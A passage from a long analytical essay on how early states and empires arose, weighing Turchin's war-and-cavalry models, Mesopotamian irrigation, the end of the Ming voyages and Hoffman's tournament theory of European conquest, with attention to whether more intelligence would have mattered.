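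Some of the evidence also fits coercion. Only one city had a defensive wall before the river moved, and nine had one afterwards. Allen and colleagues count walls as a public service, but people build them because they expect an attack, and Scott suggests that early walls may also have kept taxpayers in. The tablets do not show that anyone paid willingly. A canal also lets a ruler cut off the water of anyone who refuses to pay, and he might have dug it for that reason. But exploiting people would have been easier on land that still had a river, and the new states were not more likely to form there.

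Coercion can produce something like a government. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied armed groups in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore, rose sharply, the groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and offered protection. Gold is easy for miners to hide, so when its price rose, the groups taxed the villages where miners spent their money. Mayshar and colleagues suppose a similar difference in how easily grain and roots can be taxed.

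In the Mesopotamian towns that lost their river, cooperation better explains why governments appeared when and where they did. Allen and colleagues also call their results inconsistent with theories that emphasise coercion, but that claim is too strong because the three accounts explain different things. A farmer on a new canal near Umma needed a government to get water. He also grew barley, which an official could count and carry off, and desert lay beyond his field. The need for a canal could have brought him under a government, and the barley and the desert could have kept him there when the government began to demand more.

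### What more intelligence would have changed

In all three accounts, people already had the technical knowledge they needed, and the difficulty was deciding who would contribute and who would rule. Farmers on the northern part of the plain were using canals before the river moved, and anyone who lives on cereals has to know how to store them.

Cleverer farmers in Carneiro's valleys might have delayed the wars over land by finding ways to grow more food. But their population would have kept growing, and the losers of the eventual wars would still have had nowhere to go.

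Mayshar and colleagues think that farmers preferred crops that were hard to seize when they had the choice. If so, some stateless societies may have understood that storing grain would bring taxes. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls good root crops a "curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming and held back economic development, though the farmers who kept their harvest may not have seen them as a curse.

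The first view, that intelligence sets the limit, explains more in the case of the river. Small communities often manage water without a state. Currie and colleagues describe villages in Nepal where anyone who breaks the irrigation rules has one of his cows penned up in the middle of the village. Other villagers may milk it until he pays a fine. This works partly because everyone knows whose cow it is. Lineages spread along a 30-kilometre canal would have known less about one another, so they needed a new arrangement. In Yudkowsky's argument, a government is an invention, and perhaps brighter people would have thought of it sooner.

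The dates suggest that a lack of knowledge did not delay these states. Uruk had public buildings about a thousand years before its neighbours formed their states, so the idea was available to them. Writing, which made it easier to keep accounts, was more than 400 years old when the river moved. Around 2850 BCE, a shared government became worth its cost to the people who would have to pay for it.

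In a simulation by Currie and colleagues, members of a group can pay into a common fund, which doubles and is shared equally among all members. At the start, 95 per cent pay nothing. The group can vote to fine those who don't pay, and even the free-riders vote for a fine if they calculate that they will gain in the long run. Foresight matters here because members who could not look ahead would never vote for the fine. But in the simulation everyone accepts the result of the vote, and the members chosen to punish always do so. Real lineages had to create that obedience, and any lineage that doubted the others would comply had a good reason not to contribute, however well it understood the benefits of a canal.

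Once farmers had given someone the power to enforce an agreement, they faced the principal-agent problem. Allen and colleagues found that later governments in the region still tended to build canals where rivers had moved away. This suggests that rulers kept providing something in return for taxes, if only to keep the land taxable. But historians report that from about 2000 BCE the assemblies that had shared in decisions disappeared and slavery became more important. By then, farmers who disliked their ruler could not easily do without the canals.

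## Empires of Africa and Eurasia, 1500 BCE to 1500 CE

Apart from Egypt, the first states were little more than a city and the farmland around it. By 500 BCE the Persian Empire ruled many millions of people, and other very large empires soon followed in India, China and the Mediterranean. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, thinks that war between societies caused this growth. War is much older than empires, so he has to explain why it began to produce them, and he points to changes in weapons.

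### How war could spread cooperation

Turchin's theory is a version of cultural group selection, in which customs and institutions spread because groups that have them outcompete groups that lack them. It tries to explain how institutions can survive when individuals lose something by following them. For example, a kingdom may have a custom that provincial governors send their taxes to the capital. A governor who keeps the money gets richer, so the custom tends to decay inside any one kingdom. But a kingdom whose governors keep the taxes cannot pay its soldiers, and a neighbour with more honest governors may conquer it and put its own people in charge.

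Whether the custom spreads depends on how fast conquest works compared with decay. Let p be the share of provinces that follow the custom. In each century a fraction l of those provinces lapse, while conquest converts others at a rate that depends on c:

Δp = c × p(1 − p) − l × p

In the long run, the share of provinces with the custom settles at 1 − l/c, or at zero if l is larger than c. As an example with invented figures, suppose l is 5 per cent, so that 5 per cent of the provinces with the custom lose it each century. If c is 4 per cent, the custom dies out. If c is 10 per cent, half the provinces have it in the long run, and if c is 20 per cent, three quarters do.

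War can therefore have new effects without being new, once it becomes decisive enough for conquest to outpace decay. The wars between Carneiro's Amazon villages were not decisive in this sense, because the losers could leave. The theory also depends very little on anyone's intelligence. A kingdom can end up with good institutions that nobody in it could have designed, because the kingdoms with worse ones have disappeared.

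### A simulation of the Old World

Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets (2013), in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*, built this idea into a computer simulation of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided the land into 100-kilometre squares, and each square with farmers began as a separate polity. Squares could acquire institutions that help a large society hold together. These institutions took resources to maintain, so squares lost them much more easily than they gained them.

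Polities then attacked their neighbours. Large polities with many of these institutions usually won. The winner annexed a square and sometimes imposed its own institutions there. Large polities with too few of these institutions tended to break up. Military technology started among the nomads of the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs from Ukraine to Mongolia, and spread from square to square. Where it arrived, war became more intense and conquerors were more likely to impose their institutions. Farmland near the steppe therefore faced the earliest and strongest pressure.

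The researchers compared the results with a historical record of where large states existed in three periods of a thousand years each, which gave them 7,941 data points. The simulation explained 65 per cent of the variance in how prevalent large states were across places and periods. When the researchers left the spread of military technology out of the simulation, it explained only 16 per cent.

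That is a good result for such a simple simulation. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, reports that a later simulation by James Bennett also closely reproduced the pattern of Old World states, without including great leaders or any cultural differences except those between farmers and herders. But the comparison of 65 with 16 per cent mainly shows that large states appeared where something spreading from the steppe would have arrived. Horses also carry messages, officials and goods, so the effects of easier travel would have appeared in much the same places. Neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire, so the 7,941 points amount to far fewer independent tests.

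The people in the simulation did not differ in intelligence, so such differences are not needed to produce the map of empires, but the simulation cannot show what would have happened if everyone had been more intelligent.

### Seventeen explanations in competition

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested many theories against one another, whereas the simulation tested one theory against a weaker version of itself. They used data from the Seshat databank on 373 societies in 35 regions around the world, at 100-year intervals from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured three outcomes: social scale, which combines a polity's population, territory and the size of its largest town; the number of levels in its hierarchies; and how specialised its government was, for example whether it had full-time judges.

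They chose 17 possible causes to represent the main theories. Functionalist theories hold that states grew because they did useful things, such as digging canals or policing markets. Other theories stress religion, class conflict, or war with outsiders.

| Kind of explanation | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Yield per hectare; years since farming became common | Positive for all three outcomes |
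| Useful functions | Public works, irrigation, largest town, markets, money, writing and texts | No significant effect |
| Size itself | Population; territory | No significant effect |
| Conflict within society | Social classes, levels of hierarchy, cereals as the main crop | No significant effect |
| Religion | Gods or forces that punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | No significant effect |
| War with outsiders | Range of military technology | Positive for all three, but not significant for scale |
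| War with outsiders | Iron weapons and cavalry | Strongest effect on all three |

(The missing effect of cereals is at odds with the findings of Mayshar and colleagues, although their study compared societies at one time and this one asked what made them grow afterwards.)

The team tested whether each factor in one century predicted the outcome in the next, controlling for the outcome's current level. A simple correlation would have been little use because large states tend to have more of everything. If markets only appeared after an empire had grown, for example, they would correlate with its size without predicting its growth.

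To compare combinations of causes, the team used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the observed data under the model, and k is the number of coefficients the researchers estimated. A lower score is better. Each extra cause adds 2 points as a penalty for complexity, so it lowers the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. A model that scores 10 points worse than the best one has essentially no support.

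Models that combined agriculture with useful functions scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best models, depending on the outcome. Even a gap of 23 means that the better model, after the penalty, makes the data about 100,000 times as likely. That figure assumes the model describes random variation correctly, and the team's own checks found that it didn't quite, so the ranking is more believable than the odds.

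The best models accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in each outcome, but much of this is because a region that has a large polity in one century usually has one in the next. When the team left out each outcome's own past values, the figure fell to between 58 and 71 per cent. A model fitted to nine of the world's regions predicted the tenth about as well as it fitted the other nine.

### Iron, horses and the size of empires

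The largest polities expanded in the third millennium BCE, stagnated in the second and grew fast in the first. Their size then fluctuated around a similar level for about 1,500 years. Turchin and colleagues link the periods of growth to new weapons. Bronze swords and other hand weapons spread from about 3000 BCE, and the first states of more than 100,000 square kilometres followed in Egypt and Mesopotamia. Iron and mounted warfare spread through Eurasia from about 1000 BCE. A very large empire arose in each major part of the continent three or four centuries after cavalry arrived there.

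Chariots fit the pattern less well. According to the paper, they led to states such as the Hittite kingdom in Anatolia, which were ten times the size of their predecessors. But chariots spread in the second millennium BCE, when the paper's measure of scale was stagnating.

The case that cavalry helped create empires is strong partly because large states did not invent cavalry. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to fight on horseback, and farming societies copied them. China had to work hard to obtain enough horses. So it is unlikely that empires came first and cavalry was merely a result of their wealth.

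The team's equation for social scale, apart from random variation, is:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Agri + 0.00002 × AgriLag + 0.16 × IronCav

Scale is logarithmic. A value of 6 corresponds to a polity of about a million people, and each further point is a tenfold increase. Agri is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common. IronCav is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for a society with one of them and 2 for a society with both. The squared term slows growth more strongly as a polity gets larger.

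To find where growth stops, we set scale in the next century equal to scale in this one. With a yield of 1 tonne, 4,000 years of farming and neither iron nor cavalry, this gives

0.04 × Scale² − 0.2 × Scale + 0.06 = 0

and the stable solution is about 4.68. With both iron and cavalry, the last term changes from +0.06 to −0.26 and the solution rises to 6.07. The difference is 1.39 points, and 10^1.39 is about 25. Other changes to the same starting point have smaller effects:

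| Change | Equilibrium scale | Equivalent population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 48,000 |
| 2,000 more years of farming | 4.90 | 79,000 |
| One more tonne per hectare | 5.19 | 156,000 |
| Iron or cavalry | 5.46 | 287,000 |
| Iron and cavalry | 6.07 | 1.2 million |

This illustration is ours and uses the paper's rounded coefficients. If the coefficient of 1.2 were really 1.15, iron and cavalry would bring a 56-fold increase, and if it were 1.25, a 14-fold one. Four centuries after iron and cavalry arrive, the society in the illustration has grown only about ninefold and is still growing, which is consistent with the delay between the arrival of cavalry and the rise of the great empires.

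Of the factors in the equation, the lack of iron and cavalry comes closest to being the binding constraint on Eurasian states before 1000 BCE. Agriculture was necessary for large states but seldom enough on its own. The most common delay between the spread of farming and the first state of 100,000 square kilometres was about 2,000 years. In almost a quarter of the regions where people were farming by 500 BCE, no such state appeared before 1500 CE.

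In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) builds a general account of the last 10,000 years on these findings. He argues that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality, but also institutions that let ever larger groups cooperate for their common welfare. Laura Spinney, in a *Nature* review that Turchin quotes on his website, sums this up as the paradox that "war made us cooperative". Turchin acknowledges in his announcement of the book that the theory of selection behind his account is still controversial.

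### Did the researchers measure war?

The researchers used the variety of a society's military technology to estimate how intense its wars were. They had tried to record the harm done by war in 17 different ways, but for many societies they could not find the information. They reasoned that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours threaten them. In the societies with good records, the variety of military technology correlated at more than 0.9 with the severity of war.

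Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, built the measure from 46 yes-or-no questions about metals, missiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. A society scores a point only if there is evidence that it used a given technology. This could favour large, literate states, because they leave more texts and ruins for archaeologists to find.

In 2019 a team that included Turchin used Seshat data in a *Nature* paper, which concluded that belief in moralising gods arose after societies had become complex. Beheim and colleagues objected that the team had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The 2022 study handles gaps more carefully, filling them with a range of plausible values and repeating the analysis for each set. Its measure of iron and cavalry comes from separate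 maps of how the two spread, so missing evidence of weapons affects its main result less.

The main result has a different weakness, which is that iron and cavalry also had peaceful uses. Iron axes cleared forests, iron ploughs improved harvests, and horses let a ruler send orders and inspectors to distant provinces. The two technologies also spread so closely together that Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects. The general measure of military technology, a more direct proxy for the intensity of war, had no significant effect on social scale. The claim that war drove the growth of large polities therefore depends heavily on iron and cavalry.

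The Aztecs had formidable weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute this to the need to move soldiers and supplies on foot. That constraint could explain the small territory even if Mexican wars were as intense as Eurasian ones and the selection of institutions was as strong.

Before Captain Cook arrived in 1778, four or more chiefdoms ruled Hawaii. Soon afterwards one chief, Kamehameha, obtained Western weapons and united all the islands. He grew powerful because he had better arms than his rivals, and his rise was much too fast to be explained by better institutions that had evolved through centuries of selection. The case supports the view that conquest enlarges polities, but it provides little evidence on whether conquest makes people more cooperative.

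The great empires arose centuries after cavalry arrived, and this delay fits Turchin's theory better. If horses had only made travel easier, we might expect empires to have grown as soon as rulers had enough horses. A long delay makes more sense if people first had to develop institutions, or if societies without those institutions first had to lose to societies that had them. Breeding horses and training riders also takes time, though probably not 300 years.

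Some other factor could also have caused both the weapons and the empires. Turchin and colleagues found that societies close to the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Asia, acquired military technology sooner. They presumably also heard sooner about new religions and ways of governing. The 2022 study allows for influence between neighbouring regions and includes markets and money among its 17 causes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The researchers call their causal interpretation provisional.

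Few historians have tested these claims, and specialists on particular empires have ignored the theory rather than endorsed it. Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world who is sympathetic to Turchin's project, looked at the 20 latest works that cited the 2013 simulation. One was a dissertation on the writing of history, one was an archaeology paper, and the rest came mostly from the social and natural sciences.

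### The Inca exception

Around 1500, the Incas ruled one of the world's largest empires without iron or horses. Turchin and colleagues suggest it was probably no coincidence that the only empire of this size in the Americas arose where people had llamas to carry loads. Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a vast and varied empire, and that the 2022 paper passes over the problem. Llamas could carry goods but not warriors, and people had kept them in the Andes for thousands of years before the Incas.

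The Inca Empire is a large exception to the equation. For a society with no iron or cavalry, a yield of 2 tonnes per hectare and 6,000 years of farming, the equation predicts that growth stops at about 240,000 people, but historians usually put the empire's population in the millions.

A defender of the theory could answer that the equation describes where polities settle in the long run, and that the Inca Empire never had time to settle. It grew to its full extent in about a century, and the Spanish conquered it as it was emerging from a civil war over the succession. Perhaps it would soon have broken up. But the fact that it grew so large without the supposed requirement, even briefly, suggests that there was more than one way to overcome the limits on size. Historians of the Andes might be able to explain what the Incas did differently, which is the kind of work Scheidel would like them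 to do.

### Did empires need better records?

Neither of the two studies by Turchin's teams measured intelligence. The closest variable in the 2022 study, information systems, measures recorded knowledge. The score is based on 13 questions about writing and the kinds of text a society produced, from lists and calendars to philosophy and science. Its effect was positive in two of the three best models, but never statistically significant.

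*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) gives information a larger role. It analyses 285 polities from an earlier version of the same databank. Its main score measures overall complexity, which rises with size, government, writing, money and most other things in the data, and captures 77 per cent of the variation among polities. A second score is high when a polity has a lot of writing, texts and money for its size, and low when it is large but keeps few records.

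As complexity increased, the second score fell, then rose, then fell again, which shows that size and record-keeping did not grow in step. Polities first grew mainly in size. After a point that Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, growth in size slowed relative to improvements in writing, texts and money. After a second point, the Information Threshold, polities again grew mainly in size. Shin and colleagues infer that medium-sized polities could not grow much further until they had better ways to handle information.

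One of their examples is the Kansai region of Japan, around modern Osaka and Kyoto, which was just short of the Information Threshold in about 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. Over the next century its rulers established a national treasury and adopted Chinese script and fiscal methods. The dominant clan's territory grew considerably between about 400 and 600.

The order of these events is not enough to support the first view, because growth can also create a need for scribes. Rulers who have just conquered three valleys want to know what each one owes them. Better records could therefore be a result of earlier growth, and the next round of growth could have another cause, such as cavalry.

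Shin and colleagues take both positions on the Americas. They suggest that poor information-processing may have kept American societies small. But they also argue that most of these societies never grew large enough to need writing, probably because they lacked animals to carry people and heavy loads. The second explanation agrees with what Turchin and colleagues concluded about the Aztecs, and it implies that writing results from a society's growth.

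The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. The second score accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation among polities, and the researchers identified the thresholds by looking at graphs. They had no data on the Maya or the Aztecs. The Incas are again an exception, as the only American society in the sample to cross the Information Threshold, although they scored very low on record-keeping for their society's size. Inca officials had no writing and kept accounts on knotted cords called *quipu*. These evidently served them better than a score based on scripts and coins can indicate.

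The two studies can be reconciled if better records help only polities of middling size, because a model that averages over villages, kingdoms and empires will then find a weak effect. If records make a difference to one polity in three, for example, the average effect is only a third as large, and chance variation can easily hide it. The weak positive effects in the 2022 study are about what we would expect in that case. That study tested for curved relationships between causes and outcomes, but nobody seems to have tested whether information matters specifically between the two thresholds.

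### Which knowledge, and whose intelligence

The strongest predictors in the 2022 study are products of intelligence. Someone had to learn how to smelt iron, breed better wheat and shoot a bow from a moving horse. A supporter of the first view could therefore cite the study as evidence that states stopped growing in the second millennium BCE because people lacked certain techniques, and grew again once people had invented them.

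The study of military technology helps to show where the inventions came from. Turchin and colleagues start from a simple model of technological growth:

dT/dt = k × N × T

T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world and k is a constant. Twice as many people have twice as many new ideas, and each idea is easier to reach when there are more existing ones to combine. In the data, military technology did advance with world population, as well as with closeness to the Silk Routes and the arrival of iron and riding. The size of a society's own population and the quality of its government made no noticeable difference. Weapons, like the Tasmanians' tools in Henrich's model, depended on how many people were learning from one another, and these people were spread across many borders.

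More intelligent people would presumably have had a higher k. They might have ridden into battle centuries earlier, and large empires might then have arisen earlier too. But greater intelligence would not have given the Aztecs cavalry, because horses had died out in the Americas thousands of years before them.

The period after cavalry is harder to explain on the first view. The size of the largest polities fluctuated around the same level for 1,500 years, until gunpowder. Collective knowledge grew enormously in that time, as people invented paper, printing, the magnetic compass and decimal numerals. If a general shortage of knowledge had limited the size of polities, we would expect these inventions to have made larger ones possible.

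Classical Athens, a smaller example, had coins, widespread writing and some of the most admired thinkers in history, but only a few hundred thousand inhabitants. The Greek cities shared a language and knew they were stronger together, as they had shown against Persia, but they kept fighting one another. In 338 BCE, most of them were subdued by Macedon, a kingdom with far fewer philosophers but a better army.

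Intelligence might still have helped people preserve the institutions they had. In the formula for the governors' custom, the final share of provinces depends only on the ratio of the rate at which the custom decays to the rate of conquest, so halving the first has the same effect as doubling the second. A society might therefore have kept its institutions with much less war if cleverer governors could see that they would all be worse off once the kingdom fell, but it would have needed more war if they used their intelligence to hide revenue from the capital.

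## Gunpowder, European rivalry and the end of the Ming voyages

Europe has about 8 per cent of the world's land, but Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80 per cent of the world between 1492 and 1914, according to *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, a Caltech news page about the economic historian Philip Hoffman. Few people in 1400 would have expected this. China had invented gunpowder and had far more people than any European kingdom. Between 1405 and 1433, it sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean, decades before any European sailed there around Africa.

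Turchin attributes the growth of the great land empires to war between neighbours, and many historians explain Europe's overseas conquests in a similar way, although China also fought many wars.

### The Ming voyages

The Yongle emperor, the third ruler of the Ming dynasty, seized the throne from his nephew in 1402. He soon ordered an ocean-going fleet to be built and gave command of it to Zheng He, a eunuch in his service. On the first voyage Zheng He led about 27,800 men in 255 ships, though Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, an extract from a history textbook, gives the number of ships as 317. Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with about 90 men in three ships.

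Zheng He's first three voyages went as far as Calicut in India, and later ones reached Hormuz, Arabia and East Africa. He gave foreign rulers silk and invited them to send envoys to China. He also destroyed a pirate fleet in Sumatra and deposed rulers who displeased the emperor. The voyages brought China tribute, trade goods and a few giraffes, but almost no territory. Macmillan points out that they followed established routes and had diplomatic aims.

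### Why the voyages ended

Officials complained that the voyages cost too much and brought back too little. The emperor had many other expensive projects. He built a new capital at Beijing, rebuilt the Grand Canal to supply it, annexed Annam (now northern Vietnam) and sent five expeditions against the Mongols. His government printed money to pay its debts, and prices soared.

The fleet was a fairly small part of this spending, though, and it may even have made a profit. The ministries had to fund each voyage, but the goods it brought home went into storehouses that the emperor's eunuchs controlled. An official could therefore call the voyages ruinous based on his ministry's accounts, even if they weren't ruinous for the empire as a whole.

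Defending the northern frontier also took money that could have gone to the voyages. The Mongols were the greatest threat to the dynasty, and in 1449 they captured the emperor. His capture helps to explain why nobody revived the voyages, but not why they stopped, since the last one had ended 16 years earlier.

Court politics fits the dates better. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls, and the emperor, fearing a warning from Heaven, asked his officials for criticism. They attacked the voyages, and he suspended them. His son, who depended on the officials for his throne, cancelled the voyages in 1424. His grandson revived them in 1430, just after the death of a strong opponent of the voyages, the minister who had managed the empire's finances for three decades. An eight-year-old inherited the throne in 1435, and the officials who governed in his name closed the naval offices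 and had the ocean-going ships demolished or converted into boats unfit for the deep sea. The Mongol threat and the cost of a ship can't have changed enough to explain so many reversals in 14 years, but the balance of power between the palace and the ministries changed each time.

European courts quarrelled about money too, but a European king who gave up a venture left it to his rivals. When the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, Columbus went to Spain. Pirates raided the Chinese coast in the following century, but no foreign state had a fleet that could threaten the Ming, so officials could scrap their own fleet without any obvious penalty. The lack of a rival probably kept the voyages from resuming, though it was not why they ended.

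### Hoffman's tournament

The idea that competition between states explains Europe's rise goes back to the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, calls this a step in the right direction, but points out that French farmers also competed fiercely and their productivity hardly rose. He adds that South-East Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth had military rivalries without innovative armies. Scheidel (2017), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's 2015 book of that name, similarly asks why only Europe's wars had this effect when nearly all premodern societies fought wars.

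In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman argues that European rulers were in a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing. The prize was glory and the revenue of conquered land. He uses a simple model to show when rulers will spend heavily on such a contest.

Two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Each must first pay a fixed cost b, for example to set up an army and a tax system. They then choose how much military effort to make, z₁ and z₂, at a cost of c₁ and c₂ per unit. These unit costs include the political cost of raising taxes, so they are high for a ruler whose nobles resist him. The first ruler wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂), and therefore expects

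P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. The second ruler does the same, which gives two conditions:

P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁ and P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

Adding them together and rearranging gives the total effort:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

The first ruler's expected gain is then P × [c₂/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b, and the second ruler's is the same with c₁ on top. The following figures are for a prize of 100:

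| Unit costs | Total effort if both compete | First ruler expects, before b | Second ruler expects, before b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 4 | 20 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |

In the second row, the weaker ruler makes 4 units of effort at a cost of 16 and has a one-in-five chance of winning 100, so he expects a net gain of 4. If b is more than 4, he does better by staying out. The stronger ruler then wins the prize unopposed and has no reason to make an effort.

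Weapons improve because rulers learn from the effort they put into war. During a war, gunfounders and officers find out what works. Afterwards the other rulers copy the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, so the next war starts from a higher level. When nobody challenges the stronger ruler, there is little to learn from.

China under a strong dynasty resembled the stronger ruler in the second row. Its emperor could tax a vast population, so few neighbouring rulers could hope to gain by challenging him. Successful expansion had therefore removed much of the pressure to improve. Turchin's theory depends on conquest to spread the winner's institutions, whereas in Hoffman's theory learning stops when a conquest leaves no serious rival.

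The third row could describe eighteenth-century India, where rulers fought often but, in Hoffman's view, faced high political costs when they tried to raise taxes and centralise their finances. These rulers expect to gain as much from the contest as those in the first row, so they are just as ready to fight, but each makes only a quarter of the effort. The model can therefore account for frequent war with little innovation.

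How much a ruler learned about guns also depended on whom he fought. China's main enemies were nomads, and early guns were of little use against them. Mounted archers were far more effective, but their weapons and tactics hardly changed until the repeating rifle of the nineteenth century. A Chinese emperor could therefore fight the Mongols for decades without learning much about cannon. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of Hoffman's book on the economic history site EH.Net, finds his account of China's stagnation quite convincing. It adds that Chinese governments collected little tax and that defending against nomads left less money for navies.

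In the book, Hoffman reduces all this to four conditions. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily, use guns rather than older weapons, and be able to adopt others' improvements easily. A review in Insight Turkey quotes his conclusion that only western Europe met all four without interruption from 1400 on.

### Cheaper guns and faster fire

The major European states fought almost constantly from the late Middle Ages to 1815, and they spent heavily on their militaries even in peacetime. In 1752, a year of peace, France spent between 3 and 7 per cent of its national income on the military, depending on how income is estimated and whether one includes foreign affairs and debts from earlier wars. The United States spent 4.9 per cent at the end of the Cold War. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, count the growing capacity to tax as a key part of Europe's advantage in violence.

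To measure what rulers got for their money, Hoffman collected weapon prices from account books and archives and compared them with the cost of inputs such as skilled labour, metal and wood. If pistols got cheaper while gunsmiths' wages and the price of materials did not fall, gunsmiths must have become more productive. This inference assumes that gunmakers competed, since prices could also fall because a monopoly broke up. Hoffman argues that they did compete, because most worked on a small scale and buyers could go elsewhere.

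The last column of the table compounds his annual rates over each period:

| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth per year | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% | 2.6-fold |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.2-fold |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 3.3-fold |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.4-fold |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 6.9-fold |
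| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 1.4-fold |

Before industrialisation, productivity in a sector as large as the military rarely grew by more than 0.1 per cent a year over long periods. Handgun makers in Frankfurt raised their productivity faster than the British cotton industry did during the Industrial Revolution, mostly by learning to use less copper, which was risky because early guns sometimes exploded.

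The price data are patchy, so Hoffman often had to compare a weapon's price in one year with a 25-year average for wages or iron. As a check, he compared English weapons with spades, which are also made of wood and metal but hardly changed, and French weapons with nails. Relative to these goods, the weapons again became cheaper. The evidence is weakest for French muskets, whose growth rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But his figures don't adjust for quality, and the later muskets were much better.

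The change in quality shows in an army's rate of fire. Around 1600 a French soldier with a matchlock could fire about once a minute, and half his shots misfired. Only two in five infantrymen had a gun and the others carried pikes, so the average was 0.2 successful shots per infantryman per minute. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock and could fire three times a minute with a third of his shots misfiring, which raised the average tenfold to 2. Most of the increase came from small inventions such as the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet, the last of which let a musketeer also do a pikeman's job.

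Hoffman had no such series for Asia, but he found two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630. From these he calculated that, relative to food, muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France. The comparison is weak because the prices come from Xu Guangqi, an official who was urging the court to adopt Western weapons, and the more expensive musket may have been a special model. Food was also cheap in China. In silver, the 1619 musket cost only about twice as much as an English one.

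The movement of experts is better evidence. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, European gunfounders and officers sold their skills to rulers across Asia, and Hoffman found few experts going the other way. In 1572, after the naval battle of Lepanto, Venetian founders judged the bronze of captured Ottoman cannon too poor to reuse without adding new metal, even though people at the time salvaged almost everything, including the clothes of dead comrades.

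### How much did the guns explain?

Asian states also improved their weapons when they had rivals. Japanese warlords trained their musketeers in volley fire, in which one row shoots while the others reload, about 20 years before Europeans did. In India, the Mughals developed long matchlocks for accurate fire, which served them well until the late eighteenth century. In 1662 a Chinese army under Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist, drove the Dutch out of Taiwan.

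Hoffman's model is consistent with Japan's history. Japanese warlords innovated while they were fighting one another, and the contest stopped when the Tokugawa shoguns united the country. If that is right, Europe was unusual in that nobody won its contest, so it lasted for centuries.

The Ottoman Empire is harder to explain. It fought European powers for centuries with the same kinds of weapon, had a large arms industry and threatened Vienna as late as 1683. If rivalry with well-armed neighbours produces innovation, the Ottomans should have kept up with Europe. The historian Gábor Ágoston thinks they largely did, and that the gap was minimal until at least the late seventeenth century. If he is right, there is less to explain, but there was also less time in which better guns could have helped Europeans against the strongest states of Asia.

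Conquest also depended on European diseases, which devastated the peoples of the Americas, and on local allies, who made up most of the soldiers on the Spanish side in Mexico. According to a review on the history site H-France, Hoffman dismisses disease and gunpowder as insufficient explanations. He argues that the Chinese and Japanese would have had the same biological advantage, so disease can't explain why Europeans were the ones who took over the Americas. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that Europeans needed a military tournament to conquer the Americas. Perhaps they only needed to get there first, and Spain is much closer than China. Hoffman acknowledges that divisions among Europe's opponents helped, and that cheaper guns could not have conquered the world by themselves.

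His explanation is also less complete for conquests after 1800, when Europeans had steamships and factories to help them. They controlled about 35 per cent of the globe in 1800, and more than half of their eventual conquests came later.

A more general worry is that a theory with four conditions can explain almost any failure after the fact. Japan lacked lasting rivals, India lacked tax revenue, and China faced enemies against whom guns worked poorly. Historians could test the theory better by finding other places that met all four conditions for a time and checking whether their weapons improved, as Japan's did. On present evidence, rivalry alone did not produce overseas expansion. Rivalry led to expansion where evenly matched rulers could raise a lot of money, guns worked against their enemies, and no ruler defeated all the others, though these rulers also needed ships and often allies.

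### Intelligence in a tournament

The Ming already had the ships and navigators, so more intelligence would have done little to save the voyages. Cleverer ministers might have seen the value of a navy, or might have stopped the voyages sooner.

By the seventeenth century, Europeans knew more about gunnery than the Chinese did. The Chinese court asked Jesuit missionaries to help it make better cannon, although the missionaries said they knew the subject only from books. The Chinese craftsmen who cast the guns were probably as skilled as any in Europe, but they lacked the information about design and testing that Europeans had learned from their wars. Xu Guangqi understood this shortage of collective knowledge. He proposed getting plans from the Europeans and having them test guns made in China, but the Ming dynasty still fell in 1644.

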